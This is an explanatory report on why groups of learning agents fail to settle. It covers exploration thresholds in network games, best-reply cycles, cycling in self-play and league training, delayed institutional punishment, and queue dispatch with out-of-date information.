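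All these players have many actions, but *Complex dynamics in the Sherrington–Kirkpatrick game* (Chan and Galla, 2026) studies a large number of players with only two actions each. Every pair plays its own random game, and in each round a player must take the same action against everybody. Learning still often fails to settle on a single point. This new result supports the worry about collective instability because it shows that a group can be unstable even when each agent's choices are simple.

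Group size does not cause the failure, though. Chan and Galla weaken each pair's game as the group grows, so that the total influence on a player stays the same size. Stability then depends on how fast players forget and how far their interests conflict. When no player has a built-in preference for either action, applying a standard result on random matrices to their equations gives a simple stability condition for large groups that does not include the number of players. The state in which everyone picks each action half the time is stable if T exceeds σ(1 + Γ)/2, where σ is the typical payoff gap between a player's two actions once all the others have settled on theirs.

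### How many others each agent is linked to

In the model with p players, each player's payoff depends directly on what every other player does. Most real agents interact with far fewer others. A network game represents this by linking each agent only to its neighbours. The agent plays a two-player game with each neighbour, uses the same policy in every game, and earns the sum of the payoffs.

Hussain, Leonte and colleagues (2023), in *Stability of Multi-Agent Learning*, proved that enough exploration makes Q-learning settle in any network game. The agents reach the same resting point from every start if each agent's exploration rate satisfies

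T > ½ × s × (the largest number of neighbours any agent has)

Here s measures how far the interests of linked agents coincide. Adding the two agents' payoffs in each cell of their game gives a matrix, and the link's value is the largest factor by which that matrix can stretch a vector. The network's s is the highest value among its links. If every link is a zero-sum game, s is zero and any amount of exploration above zero meets the condition. The condition does not depend on the total number of agents.

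A fuller version of the work, Hussain, Leonte and colleagues (2024), in *On the Stability of Learning in Network Games with Many Players*, adds two alternative conditions. Under the first, each agent's exploration rate must exceed its number of neighbours times the largest change in its reward that one neighbour can cause by switching actions. This allows agents with few neighbours to explore less than the rest. The second applies when every link carries the same game. The number of neighbours in the formula then gives way to the largest eigenvalue of the network's table of links, which is never greater and is often much smaller. For three simple networks it gives these guaranteed exploration rates, in units of s:

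| Network | 15 agents | 150 agents |
|---|---|---|
| Ring, with two neighbours each | 1 | 1 |
| Star, with one hub linked to all others | 1.9 | 6.1 |
| Everyone linked to everyone | 7 | 74.5 |

Hussain and colleagues found the same pattern in simulations. The exploration needed did not change as they added agents to a ring, but it rose in proportion to the number of agents when every agent was linked to every other.

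These conditions are sufficient, so a group may settle with less exploration. Hussain and Belardinelli (2024) combined networks with randomly drawn payoffs in *Stability of Multi-Agent Learning in Competitive Networks* to find where stability ends in a typical competitive game. They assumed that all agents have the same number of neighbours, k, and a very large number of actions. When payoffs are unrelated, their condition for stability is T > √(ek), which is the many-player formula with neighbours in place of opponents. The threshold is therefore 2.3 for a ring of any size and 11.5 for 50 agents who are all linked to one another. In their simulations of games with 50 actions, adding agents to a ring did not change the threshold.

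Because real networks are less regular than a ring, Leonte, Hussain and colleagues (2025), in *Convergence and Connectivity*, studied networks whose links are random, including networks made up of communities. They proved that Q-learning settles with high probability if exploration is high enough for the expected number of neighbours. In their experiments, 200 sparsely linked agents settled at low exploration rates, whereas Sanders and colleagues had reported failures to settle with as few as five players. The proofs assume that all linked pairs play the same game, but the experiments included one game whose payoffs differed from link to link.

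Part of the contrast between sparse and dense networks comes from the size of the rewards. Each agent earns the sum of its rewards over all its links, so an agent with 14 neighbours has seven times as much at stake as an agent with two. If each agent earned the average instead, the guaranteed exploration rate in the table would be s/2 for both the ring and the fully linked network, at any size.

The many-player result also depends on how payoffs are scaled. When opponents act at random, the payoff differences between a player's actions tend to shrink with each added opponent, because they average out. Sanders and colleagues offset this by scaling payoffs up as players join. Had they kept payoffs at a fixed size, each extra player with four actions would have halved the typical difference, more than offsetting the slow growth of √(p − 1). Larger groups would then have settled more easily at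 a given exploration rate, but only because everyone would have been choosing almost at random.

The number of agents therefore affects stability through the others' combined influence on each agent's reward, relative to how much that agent explores. Whether this influence grows with the group depends on the application. In a market where all the traders move the same price, it grows as more traders join, unless the market deepens at the same rate. In a sensor network, it stays the same as sensors are added if each one responds only to its three nearest neighbours.

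### What exploration costs

The guarantees for Q-learning concern a resting point called a quantal response equilibrium, in which each agent takes better actions more often but still takes worse ones some of the time. It is usually not a Nash equilibrium. If an agent has two actions whose rewards differ by 1, it chooses the worse one 27 per cent of the time at T = 1 and less than 1 per cent of the time at T = 0.2. Hussain and colleagues proved that the reward an agent loses this way, compared with its best reply, is at most T times a quantity that grows with the logarithm of its number of actions.

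Enough exploration can therefore stabilise any of these groups, in the extreme by making everyone act at random. Leonte and colleagues cite a 2003 theorem by the economists Sergiu Hart and Andreu Mas-Colell, which shows that no learning rule can reach an ordinary equilibrium in every game if each player adjusts without using the others' payoffs. The guarantee is consistent with this theorem because it concerns a different resting point, which may be far from an equilibrium when T is high.

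Starting with a high exploration rate and lowering it gradually can reduce this drawback. Hussain and colleagues repeatedly lowered the rate of whichever agent had the most to gain by changing its policy, and stopped when the group no longer settled. In tests on 500 random games among 15 agents in a ring, this moved the group closer to an equilibrium. But the procedure needs a central controller with access to every agent's policy and rewards, which competing firms would be unlikely to provide.

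### Potentials and best-reply cycles

In some games, the incentives let learning settle without much exploration. In potential games, such as the choice between two roads, agents that learn in small steps cannot cycle, because the potential keeps moving in one direction. Hussain and colleagues list potential games and zero-sum network games among the classes in which several learning rules are known to converge.

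The drivers on the two roads overshot in spite of this because they all took large steps at once. Players in random games take small steps, but their incentives can lead them in a circle, as in rock-paper-scissors, where every move loses to another. A group can therefore be unstable because it reacts too strongly or because there is no direction in which everyone can improve. Lowering the learning rate fixes only the first problem.

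Pangallo, Heinrich and Farmer (2018), in *Best reply structure and equilibrium convergence in generic games*, measured how common such circles are in two-player games. The players take turns, each choosing the best reply to the other's last move. Play settles either at an equilibrium, where the two moves are best replies to each other, or in a closed loop, called a best-reply cycle. When the players' payoffs are unrelated, one in eight random games with two moves each has a cycle. With 30 moves each, 84 per cent have at least one, and 36 per cent have no equilibrium at which play can stop. Cycles are more common when the players' interests conflict. With ten moves each and a payoff correlation of −0.7, 97.3 per cent of games have at least one. If the players' payoffs are identical, cycles are impossible, because each reply raises the payoff of both.

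This simple count predicts what more realistic learners do. Pangallo and colleagues simulated six learning rules, including reinforcement learning, experience-weighted attraction with and without noise, and a rule by which players try to anticipate each other. They ran each rule on 1,000 random games with 20 moves, from 100 starting points per game. For each game, they divided the number of moves on cycles by the sum of that number and the number of equilibria at which play could stop. When they grouped games with the same pattern of cycles and equilibria, this ratio accounted for more than three quarters of the variation in how often each rule failed to settle. The ratio could still mispredict individual games, and some learners failed to settle even in games without cycles.

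The count helps explain why complicated and competitive games are hard to learn, whatever the details of the learning rule. It also shows how rare potential games are among all possible games once players have many moves. It covers only two players, so it does not show what happens as the number of players grows.

### Are real games like random ones?

The ecologist Robert May used the same approach in the 1970s to show that large ecosystems with random interactions tend to be unstable. Many real ecosystems have lasted a long time, so they must differ from random ones, and ecologists are still working out how. Pangallo and colleagues treat random games as a similar baseline. If real games settle more often than random ones, some special structure must explain the difference.

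Many of the games that software agents play have such structure because people designed them. Road networks have a potential function, and in some auctions honest bidding is the best policy whatever others do. Both features are extremely rare in large random payoff tables. But nobody designs the combined game that arises when pricing or trading agents from many firms meet, and Pangallo and colleagues have complicated, competitive settings like this in mind. The random-game results are a good reason not to assume that such systems are stable, but they are weak evidence about any particular system whose links and incentives someone could examine directly.

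The learning rules are simplified too, most importantly by treating learning as smooth. The theorems on Q-learning in networks assume infinitely small steps, so they do not rule out overshoot when steps are larger. Suppose drivers use Q-learning at T = 1 to choose between two identical roads, where a 60:40 split makes the busier road two minutes slower. With infinitely small steps, they always settle. With steps of ordinary size, the gain near the equilibrium is 1 − 6α, where α is the learning rate. A learning rate of 0.1 gives a gain of 0.4, and the traffic settles smoothly. A learning rate of 0.5 gives a gain of −2, and the traffic swings from side to side even though the exploration rate is the same. A stability guarantee based on exploration is therefore reliable only if the agents also learn slowly enough.

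Noise seems to matter less. The players in these models know what every action would have earned on average, whereas a real reinforcement learner usually sees only a noisy reward for the action it took. Sanders and colleagues expect noise to make irregular behaviour more common, if anything. Galla and Farmer had compared learning with and without noise in two-player games and found no dramatic difference.

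The players also face the same game in every round, so each policy is a single list of probabilities. Most reinforcement learners have to act differently in different situations, and their actions affect which situation comes next. The guarantees from Hussain and colleagues do not yet cover this case, which they name as the next step for the theory.

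## Do these instabilities appear when neural-network agents are trained together?

The learners in the mathematical models each keep a short list of numbers, while modern reinforcement learners are usually neural networks that learn from samples of their own experience. Researchers who train groups of these networks together have seen cycles much like those in the models, most clearly when the agents compete, but many groups settle into stable behavior.

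### What a network changes

A deep Q-network replaces the table of estimates with a neural network, which takes in what the agent observes and outputs an estimate for each action. The network uses the same parameters in every situation, so a correction in one situation also shifts the estimates in others. The agent stores its experiences in a memory called a replay buffer and trains on small random batches drawn from it. In a group, the older experiences were recorded before the other agents changed their policies, so each agent trains partly on outdated information about its environment.

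Rudd-Jones, Pérez-Ortiz and Musolesi (2026), in *An Agent-Centric Dynamical Systems Perspective on Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, treat the training of each agent as one part of a coupled system. Let θ₁ and θ₂ stand for all the parameters of two agents. One update is then

next θ₁ = g₁(θ₁, experience) + noise

next θ₂ = g₂(θ₂, experience) + noise

where g₁ and g₂ are the agents' learning rules. Both policies together produce the experience, so a change in θ₁ affects the next θ₂, and the other way round. The noise comes from random exploration, chance events in the environment and the random choice of batches. Models that average over a large population leave this noise out.

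### Chaos or noise?

The usual test for chaos is the Lyapunov exponent, λ, the average rate per update at which a tiny gap between two histories grows. Over h updates, the gap grows like e^(λh). A positive exponent is evidence of chaos, while a negative one means the histories come together. *On Distributional Reinforcement Learning in Chaotic Dynamical Systems* (2026) explains that when λ is positive, anyone can predict only about 1/λ updates ahead.

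Noise confounds this test because two training runs with identical starting parameters drift apart if their random draws differ. Rudd-Jones and colleagues estimate the exponent from recorded training runs by finding moments when the parameters were nearly the same and measuring how fast they diverge afterwards. Random shocks also make them diverge, so the estimate can be positive without chaos. A cleaner test would repeat the training with the same random draws and a tiny change in one parameter.

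Noise can also keep a stable group moving. If small shocks keep arriving, a group with a gain of −0.9 never finishes recovering and keeps swinging, which Rudd-Jones and colleagues call a quasi-cycle. Chaos can also occur without interaction. *Leveraging chaotic transients in the training of artificial neural networks* (2025) reports positive exponents in the training of a single network at some learning rates. A positive exponent in a group therefore does not by itself show that the agents are destabilising one another.

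Rudd-Jones and colleagues trained independent deep Q-learners in four small two-player games and in Simple Spread, where three agents must each cover a different landmark without colliding. Besides the exponent, they measured how widely the parameters kept varying and the fractal dimension of the path the parameters traced. This dimension is about 0 for a single point, about 1 for a closed loop, and a non-integer above 1 for a chaotic pattern.

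| Environment | Variation in parameters | Lyapunov exponent | Fractal dimension |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 0.10 | about 0 | 0.44 |
| Chicken | 0.12 | about 0 | 0.76 |
| Stag Hunt | 0.55 | about 0 | 0.63 |
| Simple Spread | 0.96 | about 0 | 0.44 |
| Matching Pennies | 2.35 | 0.039 | 1.15 |

Matching Pennies, in which one player wins if two coins match and the other wins if they differ, stands out. One player always has a reason to switch. An exponent of 0.039 means a small gap doubles about every 18 updates. The two figures for this game are signs of chaos by the paper's own criteria, but Rudd-Jones and colleagues interpret them as cycling. Their interpretation is safer because noise tends to push both figures up.

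The labels for Simple Spread and the Prisoner's Dilemma also involve some judgement. The two have almost the same fractal dimension, yet the paper describes the first as a quasi-cycle and the second as a fixed point. Simple Spread was the only one of the five environments with more than two agents, and under either label its agents stayed within a stable range.

The "sensitivity" in the study is mostly to training settings. In Matching Pennies, Rudd-Jones and colleagues varied the weight agents put on future rewards and the share of random actions that remained at the end of training. Cycling weakened as the weight on future rewards approached its maximum. With no random actions left, the agents settled; with a few, they cycled; and with many, noise obscured the pattern. This doesn't contradict the theorems in which exploration stabilises learning, because the agents that settled were not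 at an equilibrium. The only equilibrium of Matching Pennies is for both players to choose at random, and agents that always take the action with the highest estimated value can't do that.

### A map with a ridge

Yamaguchi (2025), in *Emergent Coordination and Phase Structure in Independent Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, looked for instability across group sizes. Her agents move around a square grid and must all reach a single goal. Each loses 0.005 per step and earns 1 on arrival. She used grids from 8 to 32 cells wide and filled between 3 and 50 per cent of the cells with agents, which gave groups of 2 to 288. She tested 19 combinations of grid size and density, with 50 training runs for each.

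For each combination, she measured how often all the agents reached the goal and calculated a stability index from prediction errors. A prediction error is the gap between the network's estimate of an action's value and the value calculated from the next step. The index is 1 minus the ratio of the variance of these errors to the highest variance in any combination.

Yamaguchi attributes instability to "kernel drift". An agent's transition kernel is the set of probabilities for what happens after each of its actions, and these probabilities change as the other agents learn. Kernel drift is another name for non-stationarity, but a more precise one because it specifies what is changing.

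She found three regimes. Agents cooperated stably on small, sparsely filled grids, but on crowded or large ones they fell into jams and did not recover. A fragile region lay between these two regimes, bounded by what she calls a double instability ridge. Sixteen agents on a grid 16 cells wide quickly learned to arrive close together. Eighteen agents on a grid 24 cells wide repeatedly learned to do so and then lost the ability. The second group had half the density of the first, so crowding cannot explain the difference.

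These repeated collapses are the study's best evidence, because they are visible in the training record. The map is weaker evidence, partly because its dividing lines depend on the 60th percentile of each measure and would split almost any varied set of results into regions. Its measure of success also gets harder to satisfy as the group grows. If each agent independently reached the goal 99 per cent of the time, all of them would arrive in 98 per cent of episodes with 2 agents and in under 6 per cent with 288. Episodes also end once total reward reaches 0.8 per agent, which in a large group can happen before the last agents arrive. The main text describes stability as falling on larger grids, but the appendix reports larger error variance on the small ones.

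The agents are also less independent than the title suggests. They share one network and one replay buffer, and are distinguished only by an identifier attached to each agent's observations. When Yamaguchi removed the identifiers, the regimes disappeared. Error variance stayed low, and success no longer depended on density. She concludes that small differences between agents cause the drift.

The test doesn't fully support that conclusion. Agents with the same policy still change one another's environment whenever that policy changes, as the two depot robots did every night. Removing the identifiers also eliminated the regime of stable cooperation, perhaps because the agents could no longer take different roles. And learning did not become steadier in every respect. The main text describes the variance of the network updates as low and flat, but according to the appendix, the updates became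 several times larger and their variance rose steeply. The experiment is good evidence that the identifiers matter, but much weaker evidence about why.

### Strategies that chase each other

The clearest instabilities in practice come from competition. In self-play, an agent trains against copies of itself. *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games* (Balduzzi and colleagues, 2019) points out that this method assumes a version that beats its predecessor also beats all earlier versions. The assumption fails in rock-paper-scissors, where an agent that favours rock gives way to one that favours paper, then scissors, then rock again. DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019) describes this cycle as an agent "chasing its tail".

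AlphaStar was DeepMind's agent for StarCraft II, a strategy video game in which many army types beat one another in cycles, as in rock-paper-scissors. In *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues compared several ways of choosing training opponents in a smaller test with one map and one match-up. Pure self-play produced an agent almost as strong as the best method did, rated 1,519 against 1,540, but its rising rating hid that it was forgetting how to beat some of its past versions. Its win rate against whichever past version gave it the most trouble averaged only 46 per cent, compared with about 70 per cent for methods that also used old opponents.

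An older remedy, fictitious self-play, trains each new version against an even mixture of all its predecessors. The hundredth version adds only about 1 per cent to that mixture, so the mixture changes less with each version, as if the learning rate were falling. In two-player zero-sum games the mixture converges to an equilibrium, although successive versions may keep switching strategies. DeepMind found that this method was not enough to produce strong agents in StarCraft.

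DeepMind's solution was a league of agents. Main agents trained to beat every other player, with extra practice against the opponents that beat them most often. Main exploiters trained only against the current main agents, to find their weaknesses, and league exploiters looked for weaknesses in the whole league. DeepMind periodically reset the exploiters so that they would find new attacks. The league ran for 44 days and produced almost 900 saved players.

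To check for cycling, Vinyals and colleagues repeatedly calculated the equilibrium mixture of all the players saved so far. Older players received little weight, which suggests that newer ones had permanently overtaken them. *Equilibrium-Invariant Embedding, Metric Space, and Fundamental Set of 2×2 Normal-Form Games* (2023) later used 888 strategies from the league to test the idea that cycles are most common in the middle of training and then fade. Late in training, players mostly did best by keeping their current strategies, as that idea predicts. Neither result shows that the final agents had no weaknesses. AlphaStar played its human opponents anonymously, so nobody could look for weaknesses over many games.

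Escalation can produce new strategies instead of repeating old ones. In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019) trained two teams to play hide-and-seek in a simulated room with movable boxes and ramps. At first the seekers chased the hiders. The hiders then learned to build shelters from boxes, and the seekers learned to climb over the walls with ramps. The hiders responded by locking the ramps out of reach. The seekers then learned to stand on a box and ride it to the shelter, so the hiders learned to lock the boxes as well.

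Nobody had programmed any of these strategies, and each one made the other team's existing policy work badly. But the agents moved on to new strategies and did not return to simple chasing. The sequence had fewer stages when the room varied less, and the agents never converged when training batches were small.

More recent work has found both cycling and progress. In *Co-Evolving Complexity* (2025), teams of attackers and defenders kept oscillating and did not reach an equilibrium. The paper describes the oscillation as useful because when one side stopped learning, the other soon stopped improving.

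In *Digital Red Queen*, Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues (2026) had a language model write programs that fought for control of a simulated computer. Training each new program against up to ten predecessors, instead of only the latest, cut the number of groups of three programs that beat one another in a rock-paper-scissors cycle by 77 per cent. Separate runs also drifted weakly towards similar behaviour, while the code stayed as varied as before. In *GPT-Red*, Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) trained attacking and defending language models together at very large scale. They reported that training was stable and that the attackers kept adapting as the defenders improved.

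Competition between learners produces cycles by default in some games. For years developers have had a workable treatment, which is to keep old opponents and train against them, but it requires someone to control the whole training process. No one has that control when rival firms' agents learn from one another in a market.

### Many teams simply learn to cooperate

Independent learners often do well on cooperative tasks, which suggests that mutual learning is not usually destructive. The standard example is independent PPO, in which each agent runs proximal policy optimisation, a common RL method, and treats the others as part of the environment. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that non-stationarity makes this unsound in theory, but that with modest tuning it competes with the best methods on some cooperative tasks. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls independent learners surprisingly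 strong, especially when they share parameters and have similar roles.

One likely reason is that PPO limits overreaction. *IPPO Learns the Game, Not the Team* (2025) explains that the method compares an action's new probability with its old one and does not reward changes beyond a set proportion of the old value in one update. In the earlier example with a = 12, the drivers went from 60 per cent on road one to 31 per cent in a single round. A limit of 20 per cent would have stopped them at 48 per cent. Small swings near the equilibrium would have continued, because they fall within the limit, but they could not have grown into large ones.

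Benchmarks usually compare independent learning with centralised training, in which agents use shared information while they learn but act separately afterwards. In *TABX* (2026), a set of simulated battles, independent PPO did well in most scenarios and beat its centralised counterpart in three. Independent Q-learning did worse than a centralised method of the same type.

The broadest recent comparison is *Coopetition-Gym v1* (May 2026), which tested 16 training algorithms, seven of them independent, in four classes of games where interests partly conflict. Independent learning matched or beat centralised training in the two classes that reward sustained reciprocity, while centralised training did better in the two that depend on coordination or on controlling free-riders. *Testing for Coordination Failures in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (November 2026) still described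 independent Q-learning as usually needing more training to reach a stable policy, which is slow convergence rather than endless cycling.

This is evidence against the idea that learning agents destabilise one another as a rule, but how widely it applies depends on the agents' incentives. When a whole team earns the same reward, the game has a potential, and theory already predicts that learning in small steps will settle, so success on such tasks is weak evidence about competing traders. The mixed-interest results are more relevant, but they compare rewards, and a good average reward can coexist with continuing swings, as the average traffic on the two roads did.

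The teams are also often small. *Coordination Matters* (2026), for example, uses two to four agents on two of its three benchmarks. Researchers also choose settings that work, and tuning a learning rate until a team succeeds in effect removes the instability.

### After training stops

All the cycles above arose while agents were still learning, but benchmark scores usually come from agents that have stopped learning. *Coordination Matters* switches learning off for its evaluations, and DeepMind tested AlphaStar in online games using snapshots from three points in training. Once every policy in a group is frozen, kernel drift ends, and so does any instability that needs continued learning.

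When training stops, the agent keeps the policy left by its last update, so an instability in training can become a fixed weakness in use. If a developer stops a rock-paper-scissors cycle when the agent favours paper, the released agent will lose to scissors for as long as it is in use. Rudd-Jones, Pérez-Ortiz and Musolesi (2025) warn in an earlier version of their study, *Understanding Individual Decision-Making in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, that unstable training can leave brittle policies that fail after small changes in the environment.

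Frozen agents can also oscillate if their policies respond to what others do. Suppose a hundred agents follow the fixed rule "use whichever server was less busy last time", and sixty start on the first server. All hundred then go to the second, then all go back to the first, and they keep alternating indefinitely. The gain here depends on how strongly the fixed policy reacts to what an agent observes, so lowering the learning rate does not reduce it.

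Many products also fall between the two cases, because developers freeze a model, release it, and later retrain it on data from its use. Each retraining is one large step in the learning process, so a group of agents could overshoot from one release to the next even if its behavior seems constant from day to day.

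## What happens when agents react to out-of-date information?

A company that retrains its agents on last quarter's data is reacting to a situation that may no longer exist. A correction that would have settled the group if made on time may come after the group has already swung back, and then it adds to the swing.

Suppose again that a hundred agents share two servers, with 60 on the first, which is 10 too many. In every round, just enough agents move to cancel the imbalance they see. If their figures are current, the imbalance is gone after one round. If the figures are two rounds old, nobody moves for two rounds because the agents still see an even split. Ten agents then move in each of the next three rounds because they see the same excess each time. The first server's deviation from 50 agents runs 10, 10, 10, 0, −10, −20, −20, −10, 10, 30, 40, and the swings keep growing.

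Smaller corrections would prevent this. When the figures are current, the limit on the correction is twice the imbalance, as on the two roads. The limit falls to about 62 per cent of the imbalance when the figures are two rounds old and about 15 per cent when they are ten rounds old, so even a small correction is too large if the information is old enough.

### Punishment that arrives late

Itkin (2026), in *Delayed Repression and Emergent Instability in Adaptive Multi-Agent Systems*, worked out how much delay a population can tolerate when an institution, such as a financial supervisor or a content moderation team, punishes a profitable but risky behaviour. The institution needs time to collect figures and deliberate, so it punishes according to how common the behaviour was some time ago.

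Let x(t) be the share of agents that behave riskily at time t. The share changes at the rate

dx/dt = x(1 − x) × [a − C·p(x(t − Δ))]

Here a is what an agent gains from the risky behaviour before any punishment, C is what it loses if punished, and Δ is the delay. The function p gives the probability of punishment, which depends on the share of agents behaving riskily Δ time units ago. The behaviour spreads when the gain exceeds the expected loss from punishment and declines when the gain is smaller. The factor x(1 − x) slows the change when almost everyone or almost no one behaves riskily.

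The probability of punishment follows an S-shaped curve:

p(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−k(x − x_c)))

It reaches one half at the threshold share x_c. The sharpness k sets how abruptly the institution switches from tolerance to punishment.

At the equilibrium share x*, the expected punishment exactly offsets the gain, so p(x*) = a/C. If the share is off by a small amount u, then

du/dt = −b·u(t − Δ), where b = k·a·x*(1 − x*)(1 − a/C)

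The number b measures how strongly the population responds to a deviation, much as a did on the two roads. Itkin's stability condition is that b times the delay must be less than π/2, which gives a critical delay of

Δ_c = π / (2·k·a·x*(1 − x*)(1 − a/C))

With k = 10, a = 1, C = 2 and x* = 1/2, b is 1.25 and the critical delay is about 1.26 time units. Doubling the sharpness k to 20 halves the critical delay to 0.63. If the institution responds without delay, the equilibrium in this model is stable however sharp the response.

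The π/2 in the condition corresponds to a quarter of a cycle. At the critical delay in the worked case, a full cycle takes about 5 time units, four times the delay. A quarter of a cycle after its peak, the share is back at equilibrium and punishment ought to ease off. But the institution is only now reacting to the peak, so punishment is at its harshest and the share keeps falling. It falls for another quarter of a cycle, until the institution's reading has also come down to the equilibrium value. By then the share is as far below equilibrium as it was above it, and with a longer delay it would be further below.

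### Why the swings stay bounded

The swings are bounded because a share must stay between 0 and 1. Itkin also proved that they are small just past the critical delay and widen gradually as the delay grows, so the population does not jump straight into large cycles. This pattern is called a supercritical Hopf bifurcation. The proof covers every S-shaped response of this form that has an equilibrium between 0 and 1.

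In the worked case, the probability of punishment levels off near 0 and 1, so doubling a deviation less than doubles the correction. The share also changes more slowly near the extremes, as it does on the two roads. Relative to its size, a wide swing therefore provokes a weaker response than a narrow one. The swings grow until the response is too weak to enlarge them further, then settle into a limit cycle.

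Bounded swings can still be very large. When Itkin solved the equation numerically with a delay 1.5 times the critical value, the share swung almost all the way from one extreme to the other if the response was sharp enough.

### The simulation with 240 agents

Itkin then tested the idea on 240 simulated agents in a network of six communities. At each step, an agent chooses to be loyal, moderate or radical. More radical behaviour earns a higher reward, especially when an agent's neighbours are active too, but it brings a larger penalty if the institution punishes it. The probability of punishment depends on an alarm level, which is the average activity a certain number of steps ago.

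He compared three kinds of agent. Fixed agents choose at random with constant probabilities, and are radical 8 per cent of the time. Reactive agents follow a simple threshold rule, which uses the old alarm level, their neighbours' activity and whether they have just been punished, but they remember nothing from earlier steps. Q-learners see much the same information and keep separate estimates for each of 36 situations. Each entry in this table is the share of 50 runs that Itkin classed as "runaway":

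| Delay in steps | Fixed | Reactive | Q-learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% | 10% |
| 4 | 0% | 80% | 18% |
| 8 | 0% | 96% | 32% |
| 14 | 0% | 96% | 50% |
| 20 | 0% | 96% | 66% |

The table uses the strong word "runaway" for a run in which more than 40 per cent of the agents were radical at any point in the last 250 of its 500 steps. For Q-learners at a delay of 20, 66 per cent of runs (33 of 50) crossed this threshold at least once, but radicals did not take over in any of them. In every run labelled runaway, the average radical share over the second half was 30 per cent or less.

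The reactive agents match the theory best. All their runs were stable without delay and 90 per cent were stable at a delay of two steps, but 62 per cent ran away at three steps. The Q-learners became less stable gradually, with no clear threshold. A sharper response also made them less stable, as the formula predicts. At a delay of 15 steps, the runaway rate rose from 16 per cent at k = 3 to 64 per cent at k = 40.

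### Does learning protect against delay?

Itkin concludes that the instability comes from reacting to old signals without memory, and that learning partly buffers it. A reactive agent turns radical whenever the alarm is low. A Q-learner's estimates still reflect earlier punishments, so it does not turn radical every time. At every delay of four steps or more, the Q-learners ran away less often than the reactive agents. This ordering also held when Itkin moved the 40 per cent line to 30 or 50 per cent.

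But with no delay, only about 42 per cent of the Q-learning runs were stable, against 100 per cent for the reactive agents. A tenth ran away and the rest oscillated. Some of the oscillation could be a false alarm, since the classifier also labelled 8 per cent of the fixed agents' runs as oscillating when only chance was moving them, but the gap is still large. In this simulation, learning made the group less sensitive to delay but also caused instability of its own, so whether it helps overall depends on how long the delay is.

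The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of memory, because the two kinds of agent differ in how strongly they respond to the alarm and how much they act at random. The theory suggests that the strength of the response matters a great deal, so a milder threshold rule with no memory might do better than the Q-learners. Itkin acknowledges that other reactive rules could be more or less sensitive to delay. The reactive agents' perfect record at zero delay also depended on the network, since 27 per cent of their runs ran away on a denser one.

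The experiment's most solid lesson is that a delayed signal can only destabilise agents that respond to it. The fixed agents ignore the alarm, so they are immune by construction. The learning rate seems to matter much less here than it did on the two roads. When Itkin varied it between 0.05 and 0.2, along with the weight on future rewards, the runaway rate at a delay of 20 stayed between 65 and 75 per cent. The Q-learners' behaviour had also levelled off by about step 200, which suggests the later swings came from the policies they had learned and not from further learning.

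Itkin also let the institution learn how hard to punish, using the same out-of-date readings. At a delay of six steps, the share of runs with runaway fell from 32 to 20 per cent, but the share with oscillation rose from 32 to 40 per cent. With 50 runs per condition, the fall in runaway could be due to chance.

### When every job goes to the shortest queue

Computer engineers met a similar problem decades ago. A dispatcher is a program that assigns incoming jobs to servers. If it knows the current queue lengths, sending each job to the shortest queue is often the best policy. Mitzenmacher, in *How Useful is Old Information?*, simulated dispatching with out-of-date queue lengths. In his main example, 100 servers ran at 90 per cent of capacity, and every decision relied on a list of queue lengths that was refreshed only at intervals.

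Even with short intervals between updates, sending jobs to the shortest queue did worse than choosing servers at random. Every job that arrived between two updates went to the few servers that had looked idle at the last update. Those servers filled up while others emptied, and after the next update new jobs went to different servers. Mitzenmacher calls this "herd behavior" and compares it to a supermarket announcing that aisle 7 is open, which soon gives aisle 7 the longest queue. Strictly speaking, this is overshoot rather than copying. Engineers had already seen it in a real system, TranSend, whose queue lengths oscillated rapidly because it updated its load information periodically.

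A delay in travelling has the same effect as a delay in information. *Randomized Routing to Remote Queues* (He, Yang and Yu, 2025) gives an example with two service stations, each 100 minutes away from the customers. Both start empty, and customers choose station 1 when the queues are equal. For the first 100 minutes, everyone sets off for station 1 because nobody has arrived at either station. When the first customers reach station 1, new customers start heading for station 2, and they keep doing so for at least another 100 minutes because it stays empty until they get there. The two queues then grow and shrink in turn, and one station may be idle while many customers wait at the other.

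He and colleagues also simulated five stations at 99 per cent of capacity, where serving a customer takes a minute on average. These are the average numbers of customers at the stations:

| Travel time in minutes | Always shortest queue | Random station | Shortest queue slightly favoured |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 103 | 492 | 103 |
| 10 | 222 | 492 | 141 |
| 100 | 1,445 | 492 | 216 |
| 1,000 | 13,467 | 492 | 358 |

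With a travel time of 100 minutes, always choosing the shortest queue leaves almost three times as many people waiting as choosing at random. But random choice ignores information that is still useful. In the last column, the dispatcher compromises by spreading customers almost evenly and giving the shortest queue a small extra chance. For identical stations, a good value for this extra chance is 0.4 divided by the square root of the travel time, measured in average service times. At 100 minutes that is 4 percentage points, so the shortest of the five queues receives 24 per cent of customers instead of 20. This small bias keeps the queues balanced and leaves 85 per cent fewer people waiting than always choosing the shortest queue.

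### How old is too old?

Pender, Rand and Wesson (2016), in *Managing Information in Queues*, derived a critical delay for two queues whose customers tend to choose the shorter one. One extra person in a queue divides the odds of choosing it by about 2.7. Customers arrive at rate λ and each one finishes at rate μ. The critical delay is

2·arccos(−2μ/λ) / √(λ² − 4μ²)

With λ = 10 and μ = 1, this limit is about 0.36 of an average visit. Pender and colleagues reproduce a hospital web page that, at 4:04 p.m., still showed the emergency-room waiting time from 3:44. If an average visit lasted an hour and the other numbers applied, the limit would be about 22 minutes, and the page's 20-minute delay would be just within it.

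When λ is less than 2μ, the formula has no solution, and no delay, however long, makes the queues oscillate. This is because a fuller queue loses more customers per minute, which corrects its length immediately, whatever the website shows. If this correction is stronger than the response to old information, the queues always settle. Itkin's equation has no such immediate correction, so a long enough delay always destabilises it. But he points out that in 2012 Ryota Iijima found a class of models close to his own that stay stable at any delay.

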